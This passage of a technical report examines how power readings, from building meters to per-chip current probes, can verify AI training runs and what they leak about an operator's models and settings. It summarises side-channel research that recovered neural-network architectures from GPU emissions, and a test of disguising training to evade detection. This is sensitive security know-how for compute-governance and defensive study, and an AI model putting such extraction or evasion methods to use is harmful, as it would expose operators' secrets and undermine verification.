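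The calculation is routine when the other figures are public. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates the step times of Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training software, from published speeds and then derives the MFU. Its formula for training time uses 8 where the rule above uses 6, because the published speeds count a second forward pass that the software ran to save memory.

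A rival could also calculate the MFU without knowing the number of parameters or the batch size if it knew the total operations the operator had declared. It could count the steps in the power readings and divide the declared total by the number of steps. If Llama 3 had used the same batch size throughout, its 15.6 trillion training tokens would have taken about 930,000 steps. Dividing 3.8 × 10^25 operations by 930,000 gives 4.1 × 10^19 per step, the same as the numerator of the equation. The rival would then need only the number of chips and their peak rate.

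An MFU calculated from a fast meter's readings and a declared total leaves out the time when training was stopped, so it reflects how well the software runs more closely than an MFU calculated from total chip-hours. Changes in batch size would distort the average, and so would steps that the operator repeated after a failure.

### What changes in the step rate could show

A rival who can't calculate the MFU could still track how it changes. If the model, batch and chips stay the same, the MFU is proportional to the step rate, so a 5 percent higher step rate means a 5 percent higher MFU. No published study seems to have tried this with a facility meter, so the possibilities below are inferences from how training works.

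Small changes in speed should be measurable. If each six-second step varies randomly by 10 percent, the average over an hour, or about 590 steps, is accurate to around 0.4 percent. That would be enough to detect the 1 to 2 percent daily variation that Meta attributed to midday heat.

A rival might also learn how well a run scales to more chips. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs, it kept the batch at 16.8 million tokens, and its reported speeds imply that the step time fell from 11.6 to 6.2 seconds. Doubling the chips made training only 1.86 times as fast, so each chip did about 7 percent less work per second. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes this drop to the smaller share of the batch that each group of GPUs received. A rival with a fast meter could have seen the site's power roughly double and the step rate rise by a factor of 1.86. If it assumed that the batch had not changed,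 it could have calculated the same 7 percent without knowing the model's size.

A sudden slowdown could point to faulty hardware, such as an overheating GPU. If the step rate drops by 10 percent for two hours, and training then stops for ten minutes and resumes at the old rate, the operator may have replaced a faulty server. Over several months, such episodes might show how often hardware degrades and how long the operator takes to notice.

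The split between high and low power within each step could help narrow down the cause of a slowdown. Suppose a one-second step normally has 0.7 seconds of high power and 0.3 of low power, and network congestion makes the exchange take 0.45 seconds. The low phase would be longer and the high phase unchanged. If heat slowed all the chips equally, the high phase would be longer instead. But a single slow GPU would look much like a slow network, because thousands of other chips would finish their calculations and wait at low power.

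A short dip doesn't prove that the network is fast, since much of the communication may overlap with computation. Choukse and colleagues found that GPU power drops when several calculations end, not when communication begins. A dip therefore shows how long the arithmetic units are short of work but not why. Its length doesn't determine the MFU either, because chips rarely reach their peak rate even when busy. A run with an MFU of 41 percent that computes for 80 percent of each step would average about 51 percent of the peak rate while computing.

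Measuring the two phases takes more readings than detecting the line. A meter that takes ten readings a second can place each rise or fall to within about a tenth of a second, and averaging over many steps would narrow that. Much faster meters may add little for a whole facility. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that server power supplies smooth out changes shorter than about 50 milliseconds, even though a GPU's power can change within microseconds.

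Software improvements would be harder to identify. If the step rate jumps by 8 percent after a restart and the site's power barely changes, the operator may have installed faster software or reduced the batch size by about 8 percent. Doubling the batch size would be easier to recognize, because the step rate would fall by about half.

The Virginia readings suggest that such changes are frequent. Mishra and colleagues write that the load's characteristics can change completely every few days, which they attribute to changes in scheduling, how the work is split among chips, and other training settings. Some patterns return after days or weeks. Their software detects when the spectrum changes without information from the operator. In a three-hour recording from July 2025, it marked the beginning and end of all five bursts between 1 and 7 hertz and raised no false alarms in the quiet periods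 between them.

With software like this, a rival could tell when an operator ran experiments and when the operator returned to an earlier configuration. The rival might even guess which configurations worked best from how long the operator kept them. The readings alone would not show what the operator had changed. At a site with several large runs, a new line could also come from a new job instead of a new configuration.

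## Power traces from individual GPUs

A building's meter combines the power use of all its chips. With a separate power trace for each GPU, an outsider could also see which chips work at the same time and which wait for others. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected such traces from 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 runs in which a finished model answered requests. They read each GPU's power about ten times a second and recorded the settings of every run, so readers can see what each setting changes.

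Most of the fine-tuning runs used four identical GPUs in one server. Wang and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a stand-in for training because both have the same forward pass, backward pass and weight update. The power readings come from the GPUs' own sensors, some of which measure only part of the time, so the traces don't show changes faster than a tenth of a second.

### How settings change the trace

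A fine-tuning trace begins with two flat stretches while the software starts up, then settles into a repeating pattern. Each forward pass is a short burst of high power, and each backward pass is longer and more uneven. To save memory, the software can use gradient accumulation, which splits a batch into micro-batches, runs both passes on each, and adds up the gradients before updating the weights. Every few steps, power falls to a low plateau while the software saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model.

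| Change in the settings | Main effect on the trace |
| --- | --- |
| More texts in each micro-batch | Longer passes, usually at higher power |
| Longer texts | Longer passes, usually at higher power |
| More micro-batches per step | More pairs of passes before each update |
| Less frequent checkpoints | Low-power pauses farther apart |
| H100 or H200 instead of A100 | Shorter steps at higher power |

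With a clear trace, a rival could simply count the micro-batches in a step and the steps between checkpoints. Telling more texts from longer texts would be harder. According to Wang and colleagues, the work in a step is roughly proportional to

micro-batches × texts per micro-batch × (active weights × text length + attention factor × text length²)

where active weights are those the model uses for each token. The last term is small for short texts, so doubling the number of texts adds almost the same work as doubling their length.

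The length of a checkpoint pause may also indicate how much data is being saved. Saves took longest in full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. They were shorter with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, and shorter still with QLoRA, which also stores the frozen weights in 4 bits. This is probably because the software had less data to write. A rival who knew the speed of the storage system might therefore estimate the size of each save, and from that the size of the model.

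### Why power levels off

Larger models, larger batches and longer texts raise a GPU's power draw only up to a limit, which is 400 watts for the A100 and 700 for the H100. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a controller on the chip adjusts its voltage and clock speed to stay within this limit. Very short spikes can still exceed it. An industry specification allows a 700-watt chip to draw up to 1,400 watts for at most 20 millionths of a second.

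Once a chip reaches its limit, extra work takes more time instead of more power:

step time ≈ (energy per operation × operations + fixed energy) / power limit

Wang and colleagues fitted the top half of this equation to QLoRA runs on H200s. Each step used about 2,176 joules plus 4.52 joules per trillion operations, and this linear fit explained 99 percent of the variation in energy.

An observer with the same calibration could estimate the number of operations in a training step from the energy it used. A step that used 33,000 joules would contain about 6.8 × 10^15 operations. QLoRA takes about four operations per weight per token instead of six, because most of the weights are frozen. The total would therefore fit a model with 13 billion weights and 131,000 tokens per step, but also one with half as many weights and twice as many tokens. The calibration would not apply to another chip or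 training method.

The same numbers show that a chip can reach its power limit while using little of its computing capacity. At 4.52 joules per trillion operations, an H200 drawing its limit of 700 watts performs at most 155 trillion operations a second, or 16 percent of its peak in 16-bit arithmetic.

During inference, the leveling off of power can hide even larger differences in efficiency. When Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B, an open language model, on one A100, raising the limit on simultaneous requests from 1 to 256 increased power only from about 350 to 400 watts. Across all the models and GPUs they tested, the same change cut the energy per output token by a factor of 17 to 72. A competitor who saw only the power level would miss almost all of that improvement.

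### How the work is split among chips

Parallelism is easier to see in each GPU's power trace than in the total. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on four H100s in two ways. With data parallelism, all four GPUs ran the same passes on different texts and then exchanged gradients, so their traces rose and fell almost together.

In the other run, each GPU held a different group of consecutive layers. The second GPU could not start on a text until the first had passed on its results, and the backward pass went through the GPUs in the opposite order. The traces therefore show peaks that move from GPU to GPU. Total power was lower than with data parallelism and surged when the work of neighboring GPUs overlapped. The two runs had steps of similar length, so the step rate alone would not have distinguished them.

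To measure how closely chips move together, Wang and colleagues start with ramps, the changes in power over a fixed interval divided by its length. For each GPU, they find the ramp size that only 1 percent of its ramps exceed, and then do the same for the GPUs' combined power. The synchronization measure is

Γ = ramp size of the combined power / sum of the individual GPUs' ramp sizes

Suppose each of four GPUs has a ramp size of 200 watts per second. If their power rises and falls together, the combined ramp is 800 watts per second and Γ is 1. If only one GPU's power changes at a time, Γ is 0.25. If one GPU's power falls exactly as another's rises, the changes cancel and Γ approaches zero.

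In 19 inference runs with tensor parallelism, which splits each layer among several chips, Γ ranged from 0.76 to 1.01, with a median of 0.93. Γ can slightly exceed 1 because it compares percentiles rather than simultaneous changes. Wang and colleagues report no Γ values for fine-tuning, so the contrast between data parallelism and successive layers is based on the shape of the traces for one model.

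Even if Γ were known for every run, it would not distinguish data parallelism from tensor parallelism, because the chips' power draw rises and falls together in both. An outsider could narrow the options by assuming that the operator follows common practice. For example, *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) tests several kinds of parallelism on H100, H200 and AMD MI250 clusters but keeps tensor parallelism within a single server to reduce communication overhead. If an operator does the same with eight-GPU servers, each layer is split across at most eight chips.

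Large training runs also make the turn-taking less obvious. They usually send many micro-batches through the groups of layers one after another, like cars on an assembly line, so that most chips are busy most of the time. This is pipeline parallelism. In its simplest form, the share of time each chip waits is

(stages − 1) / (micro-batches + stages − 1)

where a stage is one group of layers. With four stages, each chip waits 75 percent of the time if there is one micro-batch and 16 percent if there are sixteen. The staggering would then be clearest at the beginning and end of each step.

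Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs with 16 pipeline stages, or 1,024 GPUs per stage. A rival with a power trace from every GPU might be able to sort the GPUs into 16 sets by when they start work in each training step. That would reveal the number of stages, but not how the 1,024 GPUs in each set were divided between tensor and data parallelism. This is an inference from how pipelines work, and nobody seems to have tested it on a large run.

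Parallelism also affects total energy. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *The Energy Consumption of Transformer Fine-Tuning*, modeled the energy use of 410 configurations of BERT, an older language model, on a server with eight RTX 2080 Ti GPUs. A model based only on computation and memory traffic explained 78 percent of the variation in energy. Adding parallel efficiency and architectural differences raised this to 85 percent. Sharded data parallelism, in which the GPUs divide the stored weights but process separate texts, used less energy than tensor parallelism on the same number of GPUs.

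The size of this effect is much less certain than its direction. Relative to a single GPU, the fitted equation multiplies energy by about 217 for sharded data parallelism and 2,100 for tensor parallelism. These factors can't be actual increases in energy use, since all the measured energies lie within a factor of about a thousand. Zoubeirou a Mayaki also estimated parallel efficiency from speedup curves and did not test pipeline parallelism. But if parallelism changes the energy used for the same computation at all, a verifier who wants to calculate operations from an energy total has another unknown to account for.

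### Which chip is installed

Some GPU models are easy to tell apart by their power traces. Wang and colleagues served Qwen3-14B on four GPUs of each type, with 32 requests in progress at once. The requests tended to finish and be replaced together, which produced a regular cycle in power draw.

| GPU | Combined power of four GPUs | Length of the cycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | About 1.15 kW, with spikes of about 0.4 kW | 5.3 s |
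| H100 | About 1.75 kW | 2.8 s |
| H200 | About 1.70 kW | 2.5 s |

The A100 is easy to identify from its power trace, but the H100 and H200 are hard to tell apart. These two have the same power limit and peak 16-bit speed and differ mainly in memory. Their traces were also similar during fine-tuning, although the H200 drew somewhat more power.

An outsider who didn't know the workload would have more trouble. The cycle for Qwen3-14B was 5.2 seconds on a single H200, almost the same as on four A100s. On one H100, storing the model's weights in 8 bits instead of 16 shortened the cycle from 6.9 to 4.8 seconds. The power level would help separate some of these cases, but a server's owner can change the power limit. Some of the H100 servers that Wang and colleagues rented had limits of only 525 to 599 watts.

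Idle power is not a reliable sign of a chip's generation either. With a model loaded but no requests, an A100 drew 73 watts and most H100s drew 126, but the H100s on one host drew only 78, so a rival relying on idle power could easily have mistaken them for A100s.

A high reading is more useful because it can rule out chips with lower power limits. For example, a GPU that averages 650 watts for an hour can't be a normal A100. Jain and colleagues report that the power limits of AMD and NVIDIA GPUs rose from 300 watts to more than 1,400 over four generations.

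### Recognizing training

Rahman and Tajdari do the reverse and infer what kind of work a GPU is doing from its readings. Once a second, they record nine signals that NVIDIA GPUs report: power, temperature, two clock speeds, GPU utilization, memory activity, memory in use, and data traffic in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the computer. They collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and trained a classifier to detect AI training from 30-second stretches of readings.

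The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time, and it labeled about 3 percent of non-training work as training. It first separates AI work from other work, partly by how much power and memory the GPU uses. To separate training from inference, it uses how the signals vary and repeat rather than their levels.

The results give limited evidence that hardware affects the power readings. When the researchers trained the classifier on one data-center GPU and tested it on another, accuracy was consistently above 90 percent. When they trained it on a consumer GPU, accuracy on data-center GPUs was often below 50 percent, which is worse than guessing between two answers. Part of the drop may come from the workloads, since GPUs with little memory could not run all of them.

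The classifier scored at least 99.4 percent on each of the nine GPU models when it was fitted only to data from the other eight. Training workloads therefore look similar enough across chips for a verifier to recognize them on an unfamiliar model. Rahman and Tajdari did not test whether the classifier could identify the chip, but some of the other signals could make that easy. For example, if a GPU's readings show 120 gigabytes of memory in use, it can't be an 80-gigabyte H100.

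An off-chip power meter would not provide those signals. The classifier uses 166 statistics from the nine signals, and only about a fifth of them depend on power or temperature alone. Temperature probably adds little, because it mostly follows power with a delay. Rahman and Tajdari don't report the classifier's accuracy using power readings without the memory and traffic counters, so the 98.2 percent figure doesn't show how accurate it would be with only a power meter.

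A test on a desktop with one RTX 5080 compared the GPU's own power readings with those of a smart plug. Across 13 ordinary workloads, power at the wall was about 0.97 times the GPU's reading plus 76 watts, with a typical error of 38 watts. A wall meter can therefore track a single GPU's power fairly well, although the processor and other parts of the computer add noise.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, provides better evidence on power alone. The study recorded power over time on a single GPU. Its classifier learned only from the power traces of Llama training runs, then measured how much other traces differed from them. Training runs of Qwen, another family of language models, were close to the Llama runs. Inference and the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier, were farther away, and BERT training was near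 the classifier's boundary.

This result is encouraging for a verifier, who wants to recognize training regardless of the model. It is also somewhat reassuring for an operator, because two separately developed families of language models looked much alike. But the classifier was designed to recognize training, and one designed to distinguish Llama from Qwen might detect differences that this one did not need.

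Power alone may be enough to count operations, as it was in *FLOP Around and Find Out*, the study of two linked V100s described earlier. But all of that study's runs used data parallelism, so the memory and traffic counters might be more useful where the parallelism varies.

### From a trace back to the settings

Utilization looks like the most practical efficiency figure to infer from power readings. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* measured nearly 3,000 training runs on six GPU models to predict power from model FLOPs utilization (MFU). On the A100, power rose by about 4.5 watts for each percentage point of MFU, and a single line fitted to the chip's data had an average error of 11 percent. Fitting a separate line for each combination of number format and batch size reduced the error to around 1 percent across the six GPU models.

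For a competitor estimating MFU from a reading of 300 watts, an 11 percent error is 33 watts, or about 7 percentage points of MFU. If the competitor knew the number format and batch size, and the slope stayed about the same, a 1 percent error would leave the MFU estimate uncertain by less than one percentage point.

The uncertainty would be larger in practice because these runs each used one GPU, so they had no network delays or waiting for other chips. Power also tracks MFU poorly when memory limits the speed. With one text per batch, the A100s averaged an MFU of 0.4 percent at 189 watts, while with 128 texts they reached 28 percent at 307 watts.

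GPU readings may reveal other details too. *Energon* (2025) uses a GPU's power and temperature to learn about the transformer (the type of model behind most language models) running on it. Wilkins and colleagues recorded a power trace from an H100 serving about one request every four seconds. Each sharp rise in power matched the arrival of a request and each drop matched a completed one, so an observer could count individual requests at such low traffic.

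No published study seems to have recovered a training run's batch size or parallelism strategy from GPU power traces. Most research predicts power from known settings to help plan power supplies or save energy. Even an accurate prediction method may not work in reverse, since several combinations of settings can produce the same trace. But *LLM-PowerTrace* includes the settings for every run, so researchers could use it to train a classifier to infer them from the traces.

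### What remains in a rack or building total

If a meter records only the total power of many chips, an outsider can't see which GPU works first when each holds a different group of layers, or whether the work is uneven among them. When Wang and colleagues served a model that uses only some of its weights for each token, most of the dips in power appeared on one of its two GPUs. The total would still contain the dips, but it wouldn't show that most came from one GPU.

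A chip's power limit is also harder to identify from a total. A rack whose GPUs draw 28 kilowatts could contain 40 chips at 700 watts each or 70 at 400, so an observer would need to know how many there are. At a large inference site, the observer couldn't distinguish individual requests from thousands of others.

Patterns that the GPUs share remain in the total when their power traces are added together. In the tensor-parallel runs, the median Γ was 0.93, meaning the combined ramps were nearly as large as if every GPU had changed power at the same moment. In data-parallel training, the total has the same shape as a single GPU's trace, including the pauses for checkpoints and the step rate that a fast facility meter can detect. Micro-batches might also be visible in the total if each one took about a second and other jobs at the site didn't obscure them.

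With pipeline parallelism, a rack meter's readings depend on where the operator places the stages. If each rack held one stage, separate rack meters could still reveal the order in which the stages start. If every rack held a complete copy of the pipeline, the racks' readings would look much the same and wouldn't show that order, because each would combine the power used by all the stages.

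## Current probes on a single chip

Chips report their own power use at most a few dozen times a second, and the readings pass through the operator's software. A current probe owned by the verifier avoids both limits. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped one around the supply cables of a single NVIDIA H200 and took about ten million readings a second. That is about 10,000 times the sampling rate at which Harack and colleagues had warned that an attacker might extract data.

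The probe is a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that picks up the magnetic field around a cable when the cable's current changes. It responds to fluctuations between 34 hertz and 30 megahertz and does not detect a steady current.

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Each model ran inference and three kinds of training: full fine-tuning, LoRA and gradient accumulation. They also recorded 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting, copying memory and leaving the chip idle. Ten recordings of each workload gave 930 five-second traces, each with about 49 million readings.

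The classifier reduces each trace to 30 statistics, such as the share of the signal in each frequency band. It first determines whether the work is AI, then whether it is training or inference. On models it had not seen, it was right 97 percent of the time, while always guessing "training" would have been right 55 percent of the time. In the inference recordings, the models read text but never generated any, so the result doesn't cover decoding, which makes up much of the work in a real service.

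Rahman and Tajdari reached similar accuracy with on-chip telemetry read once a second, so recognizing training doesn't require a fast probe. The probe does, however, need only five seconds of data.

### Why the weight update stands out

Training and inference both run a forward pass, but only training updates the weights. During an update, the chip fetches each weight and its gradient from memory, does a little arithmetic and writes the new weight back. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit the update, leaving the arithmetic units waiting much of the time. That would explain why the signal becomes quieter and shifts toward lower frequencies. They also tried disguising training as inference, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 percent and made some runs harder to detect.

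The update might also give a rival a clue to the model's size. If memory speed sets its length, then

update time ≈ weights updated on the chip × bytes moved per weight / memory speed

An H200 can move about 4.8 trillion bytes a second, so updating 14 billion weights at 10 bytes each would take about 29 milliseconds, which a probe this fast could time easily. In a large run that splits the weights across chips, the timing would give only each chip's share, which depends on the parallelism strategy. A rival would also have to guess the bytes per weight, which vary with the number format and the update method. No published study seems to have tried to estimate the number of weights this way.

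### What the probe picks up and what it misses

Gargiulo and Kulp found that less than 2 percent of the power in the signal from AI work was above 20 kilohertz, both in inference and in every phase of training. The phases differed most clearly below 200 hertz. Without aliasing, 40,000 readings a second would therefore capture nearly all of the signal. The researchers tested this by removing some of the readings from their recordings and measuring the accuracy again.

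| Readings per second | Accuracy | Average F1 score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9.8 million | 96.6% | 0.955 |
| 610,000 | 96.8% | 0.959 |
| 76,000 | 92.1% | 0.901 |
| 38,000 | 94.6% | 0.928 |

The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms, and the average gives the three classes equal weight. At the lowest rate, with 1/256 as many readings, the classifier mislabeled about 50 of the 930 traces instead of 32. It did slightly worse at 76,000 readings a second than at 38,000, so differences of two or three points may be partly due to chance.

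A verifier could therefore use a much slower probe, which would leak somewhat less information. For example, the idle GPU's signal contained a tone at 500 kilohertz, which might help an outsider identify the hardware if it comes from the card's voltage regulators. A probe that takes 38,000 readings a second could not measure this tone at its true frequency.

The probe's lower limit of 34 hertz prevents it from measuring average power, so a rival could not use it to calculate the energy of a run or the energy per operation. The probe also measures current but not voltage. Kimpson, who used the same type of probe, notes that it misses any current the card draws through its slot in the server.

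A power cycle that repeats once a second is also below the probe's lower frequency limit, though a fast building meter would show it directly. If the probe acts as a simple filter, it registers only about 3 percent of that swing.

However, this doesn't hide the step rate. The fast fluctuations weaken at every update, so an observer can time the updates. One of the 30 statistics in Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier estimates this rate. A five-second recording would be too short for a run like Llama 3 405B, whose steps take about 6.1 seconds, but a probe can record for hours. A rival could then put the step time into the same MFU equation used with a building meter, but would still need the equation's other inputs.

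### Comparing the current with a declaration

A classifier has to learn to recognize training from examples, and it may not work as well on another setup. Kimpson trained two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on their published recordings and applied both to new recordings. One version mistook 2.4 percent of prefill for training. The other, which had also learned from examples of disguised training, labeled all of the prefill as training.

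Scher and Thiergart had suggested an alternative that needs no examples of forbidden work. An inspector gets temporary access to the operator's code, confirms that the chips are running permitted work, and records their readings. After that, the inspector only checks whether new readings resemble the recorded ones. Kimpson found no earlier test of this idea with off-chip signals. He tried it in November 2026 on one H200, taking about 200,000 readings a second for a total of 23.4 hours.

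The declared work was prefill, decode and idling on a chip that served one small language model with 168 million parameters. Kimpson's software computes 25 statistics for each five-second window and compares them with those of the declared work using an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random. A window that ends up alone after a few splits is unusual, and the software flags it if its score passes a threshold based on separate recordings of declared work.

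The software flagged at least 99.9 percent of windows that contained training. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when three of five successive windows looked unusual. During one test day, it detected all 188 episodes of undeclared training, with a median delay of 3 seconds. The episodes lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

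That false-alarm rate is uncertain, because the chip was active for only about half an hour of those 8.8 hours. It would also be too high for a large site. If 10,000 chips each caused one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 27,000 a day. They would probably have to ignore alarms from single chips and look for alarms from many chips at once, an approach Kimpson did not test.

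An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. In Kimpson's test, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time while the chip ran undeclared programs that had nothing to do with AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but doesn't prove a violation. In each inquiry, the operator could have to tell the verifier more about its work than the probe readings revealed.

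### What the verifier has to see and store

The reference recordings in Kimpson's experiment total about 85 minutes, or 2 gigabytes of raw data at two bytes per reading. The comparison uses only the 25 statistics for each window, about 25,500 numbers in all, so a verifier could probably delete the raw recordings. The statistics might still contain some sensitive details, such as how often a pattern repeats.

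The reference recordings have to cover everything the operator declares. When Kimpson left prefill out, the software flagged every prefill window. The recordings also have to span several days. With a short reference from a single decoding run, the software flagged 29 percent of decoding on other days, compared with 11 percent of the rest of that run. Since the operator controls the chip, an inspector has to witness the recording. Some flaws in a reference make the monitor miss training, so Kimpson recommends periodically testing the monitor with work the verifier knows is training.

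An agreement that caps training would probably still permit smaller runs, which the operator would also have to declare. If each configuration had its own signature, the inspector would need a new reference whenever the operator changed the batch size or the parallelism strategy, perhaps every few days at a site like the one in Virginia.

Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors would need to see the code again after every major change, and that this "could pose privacy and security risks". They suggest using a neutral party, such as inspectors who live on site and have limited contact with their home country. An inspector with access to the code could read the settings directly, so in this scheme protecting the operator's engineering secrets depends more on the inspector than on the probe.

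### What researchers have recovered from chip emissions

Security researchers have studied the same kind of signal as a way to steal models. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) placed a $3 magnetic sensor next to a GPU's power cable while the GPU ran a network they treated as unknown. They recovered the exact sequence of operations for 40 of 64 test networks and estimated settings such as the size of each layer's filters with 96 to 97 percent accuracy. They also rebuilt seven well-known image classifiers from the recovered designs and trained them, and the copies performed about as well as the originals.

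Maia and colleagues' sensor took only 47,000 readings a second, close to the lowest rate at which Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier still worked. Maia's team expected a slower sensor to miss short operations, so a lower rate would offer some protection against this kind of theft. But a probe just fast enough for the classifier is also nearly fast enough for the theft.

More recent work doesn't need a sensor inside the computer. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, Xiao, Feng and colleagues used an antenna to recover model architectures from up to 6 meters away, and in some tests through a wall. Across five consumer GPUs, they identified the number and types of layers with 97.6 percent accuracy and the layers' settings with 94.0 percent accuracy. An operator therefore has reason to worry about anyone with a suitable antenna near its chips, even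 if no agreement puts probes on the chips.

Each experiment used a single GPU running inference. Xiao and colleagues leave models spread over several GPUs to future work and say that unconventional designs are hard to recover. Some of what the attacks reveal would be less valuable if the target were a language model, since most companies use variants of the same published design. A competitor would be more interested in the number and size of the layers, or in any departure from that design.

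The weights are much harder to recover. Maia and colleagues found that their signal depended on the kind of operation, not on the numbers involved. *Kraken* (2026) reports extracting weights from a GPU at close range and finding early signs of leakage from language models from one meter away. But *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) points out that attacks so far have recovered only a few weights, either from the first layers of small models or by assuming that the attacker already knew the weights in earlier layers.

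Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements. Even with 200,000 recordings, the attacker could not copy ResNet-18, a small image classifier, well enough to match its accuracy. With realistic noise, copying the first layer alone took more than ten million recordings. The researchers conclude that recovering a model's exact weights under realistic conditions "remains an open challenge".

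### Whether such a probe is unintrusive

A probe on each chip requires much more access than a building meter. Gargiulo and Kulp write that it needs physical access to the hardware and probably continuous on-site monitoring by the regulator. Probes could also be difficult to install in large training clusters. The H200 they used is a plug-in card with its own power cable, but these clusters mostly use GPU modules that draw power through a shared circuit board, so there is no separate cable to clamp. A verifier might then need the redesigned servers that Baker and colleagues mention.

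The readings could also expose sensitive information. They contain no code or training data, and they leave out the total energy, which even the cheapest meter records. But they can show the step rate and the length of each phase, and earlier attacks suggest they could reveal parts of the model's design. Nobody seems to have tested this on a verifier's recordings of a large training run. Gargiulo and Kulp have published their traces labeled by model, so researchers could start by checking whether a classifier can tell the 17 models apart.

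A raw trace from such a probe is therefore intrusive in both senses, and an operator would have good reason to protect it as closely as its software. But the verifier doesn't need the trace itself. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier reduces 49 million readings to 30 statistics, then uses those to assign one of three labels. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators could physically limit the amount and content of the data a sensor sends out. If only the label left the building, the probe would still be intrusive to install, but its output would reveal very little about the operator's engineering.

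## How coarse the readings can be

An agreement could limit the information that leaves a data center by using a sensor that sends out only a label, or by giving the verifier ordinary power readings averaged over intervals long enough to blur the details. The table compares intervals from a whole training run down to less than a millisecond. "Measured" means researchers recorded the effect on real hardware, "simulated" means it comes from a computer model of a data center, and "inferred" means it follows from published figures or from how training works.

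| Interval | Meter | What the reading confirms | What the reading exposes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole run | Site | The site used enough energy for the declared run (inferred) | Average energy per operation and a rough utilization (inferred) |
| One day | Site | Whether the site could have hosted a run of a given size (inferred) | Start and end dates, long stoppages (inferred) |
| Fifteen minutes | Site | How long a run lasted, if it used most of the site (inferred) | Number and length of stops (inferred); share of servers in use, daily demand (simulated) |
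| One minute | Site | The same, to the minute (inferred) | 30-second pauses to save the model (inferred) |
| One second | Site | Training, in about a third of five-minute recordings (simulated) | Step rate of runs with slow steps (inferred) |
| One second | A chip's own sensors | Whether the chip is training, with 98 percent accuracy (measured) | Memory in use, data traffic (measured) |
| Half a second | Site | Training, in 94 percent of five-minute recordings (simulated) | Step rate, sometimes at the wrong frequency (simulated) |
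| 0.1 second | Site | Training, in nearly every recording (simulated) | Step rate (measured at one site in Virginia); length of the busy and quiet phases (inferred) |
| 0.1 second | Each chip | Individual training steps (measured) | Micro-batches, saves, the order in which chips work (measured) |
| Below a millisecond | One chip's supply cable | Training or inference, with 97 percent accuracy (measured) | Step rate (measured); parts of a model's design (measured on image classifiers) |

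Where readings are taken matters as much as how often. At one reading per second, most simulated training runs go undetected with a meter on the whole site, while nearly all real ones can be identified with a chip's own sensors, partly because these also report memory use and traffic.

### Whether a site could have hosted a run

Coarse readings are most useful for ruling things out. Llama 3 405B used about 2.05 picojoules per operation if we count only its GPUs, at their rated power. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the former US reporting rule, needs

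10^26 × 2.05 × 10^-12 = 2.05 × 10^14 joules

or about 57 gigawatt-hours. Over 90 days, that is an average of 26 megawatts.

A site meter would show more because it also measures the cooling and the rest of the servers. With the overheads assumed earlier for Llama, the run would use about 110 gigawatt-hours, or 51 megawatts for 90 days. Newer chips would lower that figure. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) describe a Meta cluster with 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs and 150 megawatts of power, or about 1.8 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the other equipment. They report that a GB200 does twice as much work per watt as an H100. The whole site would therefore need roughly 26 megawatts to do the run on GB200s, enough for about 14,000 GPUs.

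A run that draws 26 megawatts for 90 days uses about 630 megawatt-hours a day. A site with GB200s that never used more than 200 megawatt-hours in a day would have needed about nine months to finish that run, so it almost certainly didn't finish one in 90 days.

To rule out a site firmly, though, a verifier should use the lowest plausible energy per operation instead of a typical one. An H100 that somehow ran at its peak 16-bit speed would use 0.71 picojoules per operation, which lowers the energy requirement to 20 gigawatt-hours, or 9 megawatts for 90 days. Using 8-bit numbers would cut that by about half, and newer chips would lower it further. A site whose energy use falls between this minimum and the typical figure probably didn't host the run but could have.

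A high energy total is weak evidence of what a large site is doing. A site that draws 100 megawatts uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day, enough to finish the run on H100s in about 46 days, but it could use the same energy to serve customers. Because energy per operation is ambiguous, an operator could also hide undeclared work, up to 1.16 machines' worth in the worst case on an A100.

### What averaging leaves of a training step

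Suppose a site draws about 100 megawatts, and its power swings by 30 megawatts with every training step, about 0.9 times a second. By the averaging formula for a fast facility meter, the most that can survive is

30 MW / (π × step rate × averaging window)

With a one-minute window, that is about 180 kilowatts, and with fifteen minutes about 12. These are upper limits, because a window that contains a whole number of steps leaves nothing. (If power jumped between two levels instead of changing smoothly, up to about 280 kilowatts could survive one-minute averaging.)

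Slower cycles are easier to see in coarse readings. A training step of Llama 3 405B took about 6.1 seconds. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) uses a power trace from a commercial training rack, and the largest dips in that trace came about 22 seconds apart.

| Length of the cycle | Most that survives one-minute averaging | Most that survives fifteen-minute averaging |
| --- | --- | --- |
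| 1.1 seconds | 180 kW | 12 kW |
| 6.1 seconds | 970 kW | 65 kW |
| 22 seconds | 3.5 MW | 230 kW |

A good billing meter is typically accurate to within 0.2 or 0.5 percent, which is 200 or 500 kilowatts at this site. Given that margin of error, one-minute averages just about hide a one-second step but not a 22-second cycle, and fifteen-minute averages hide nearly everything.

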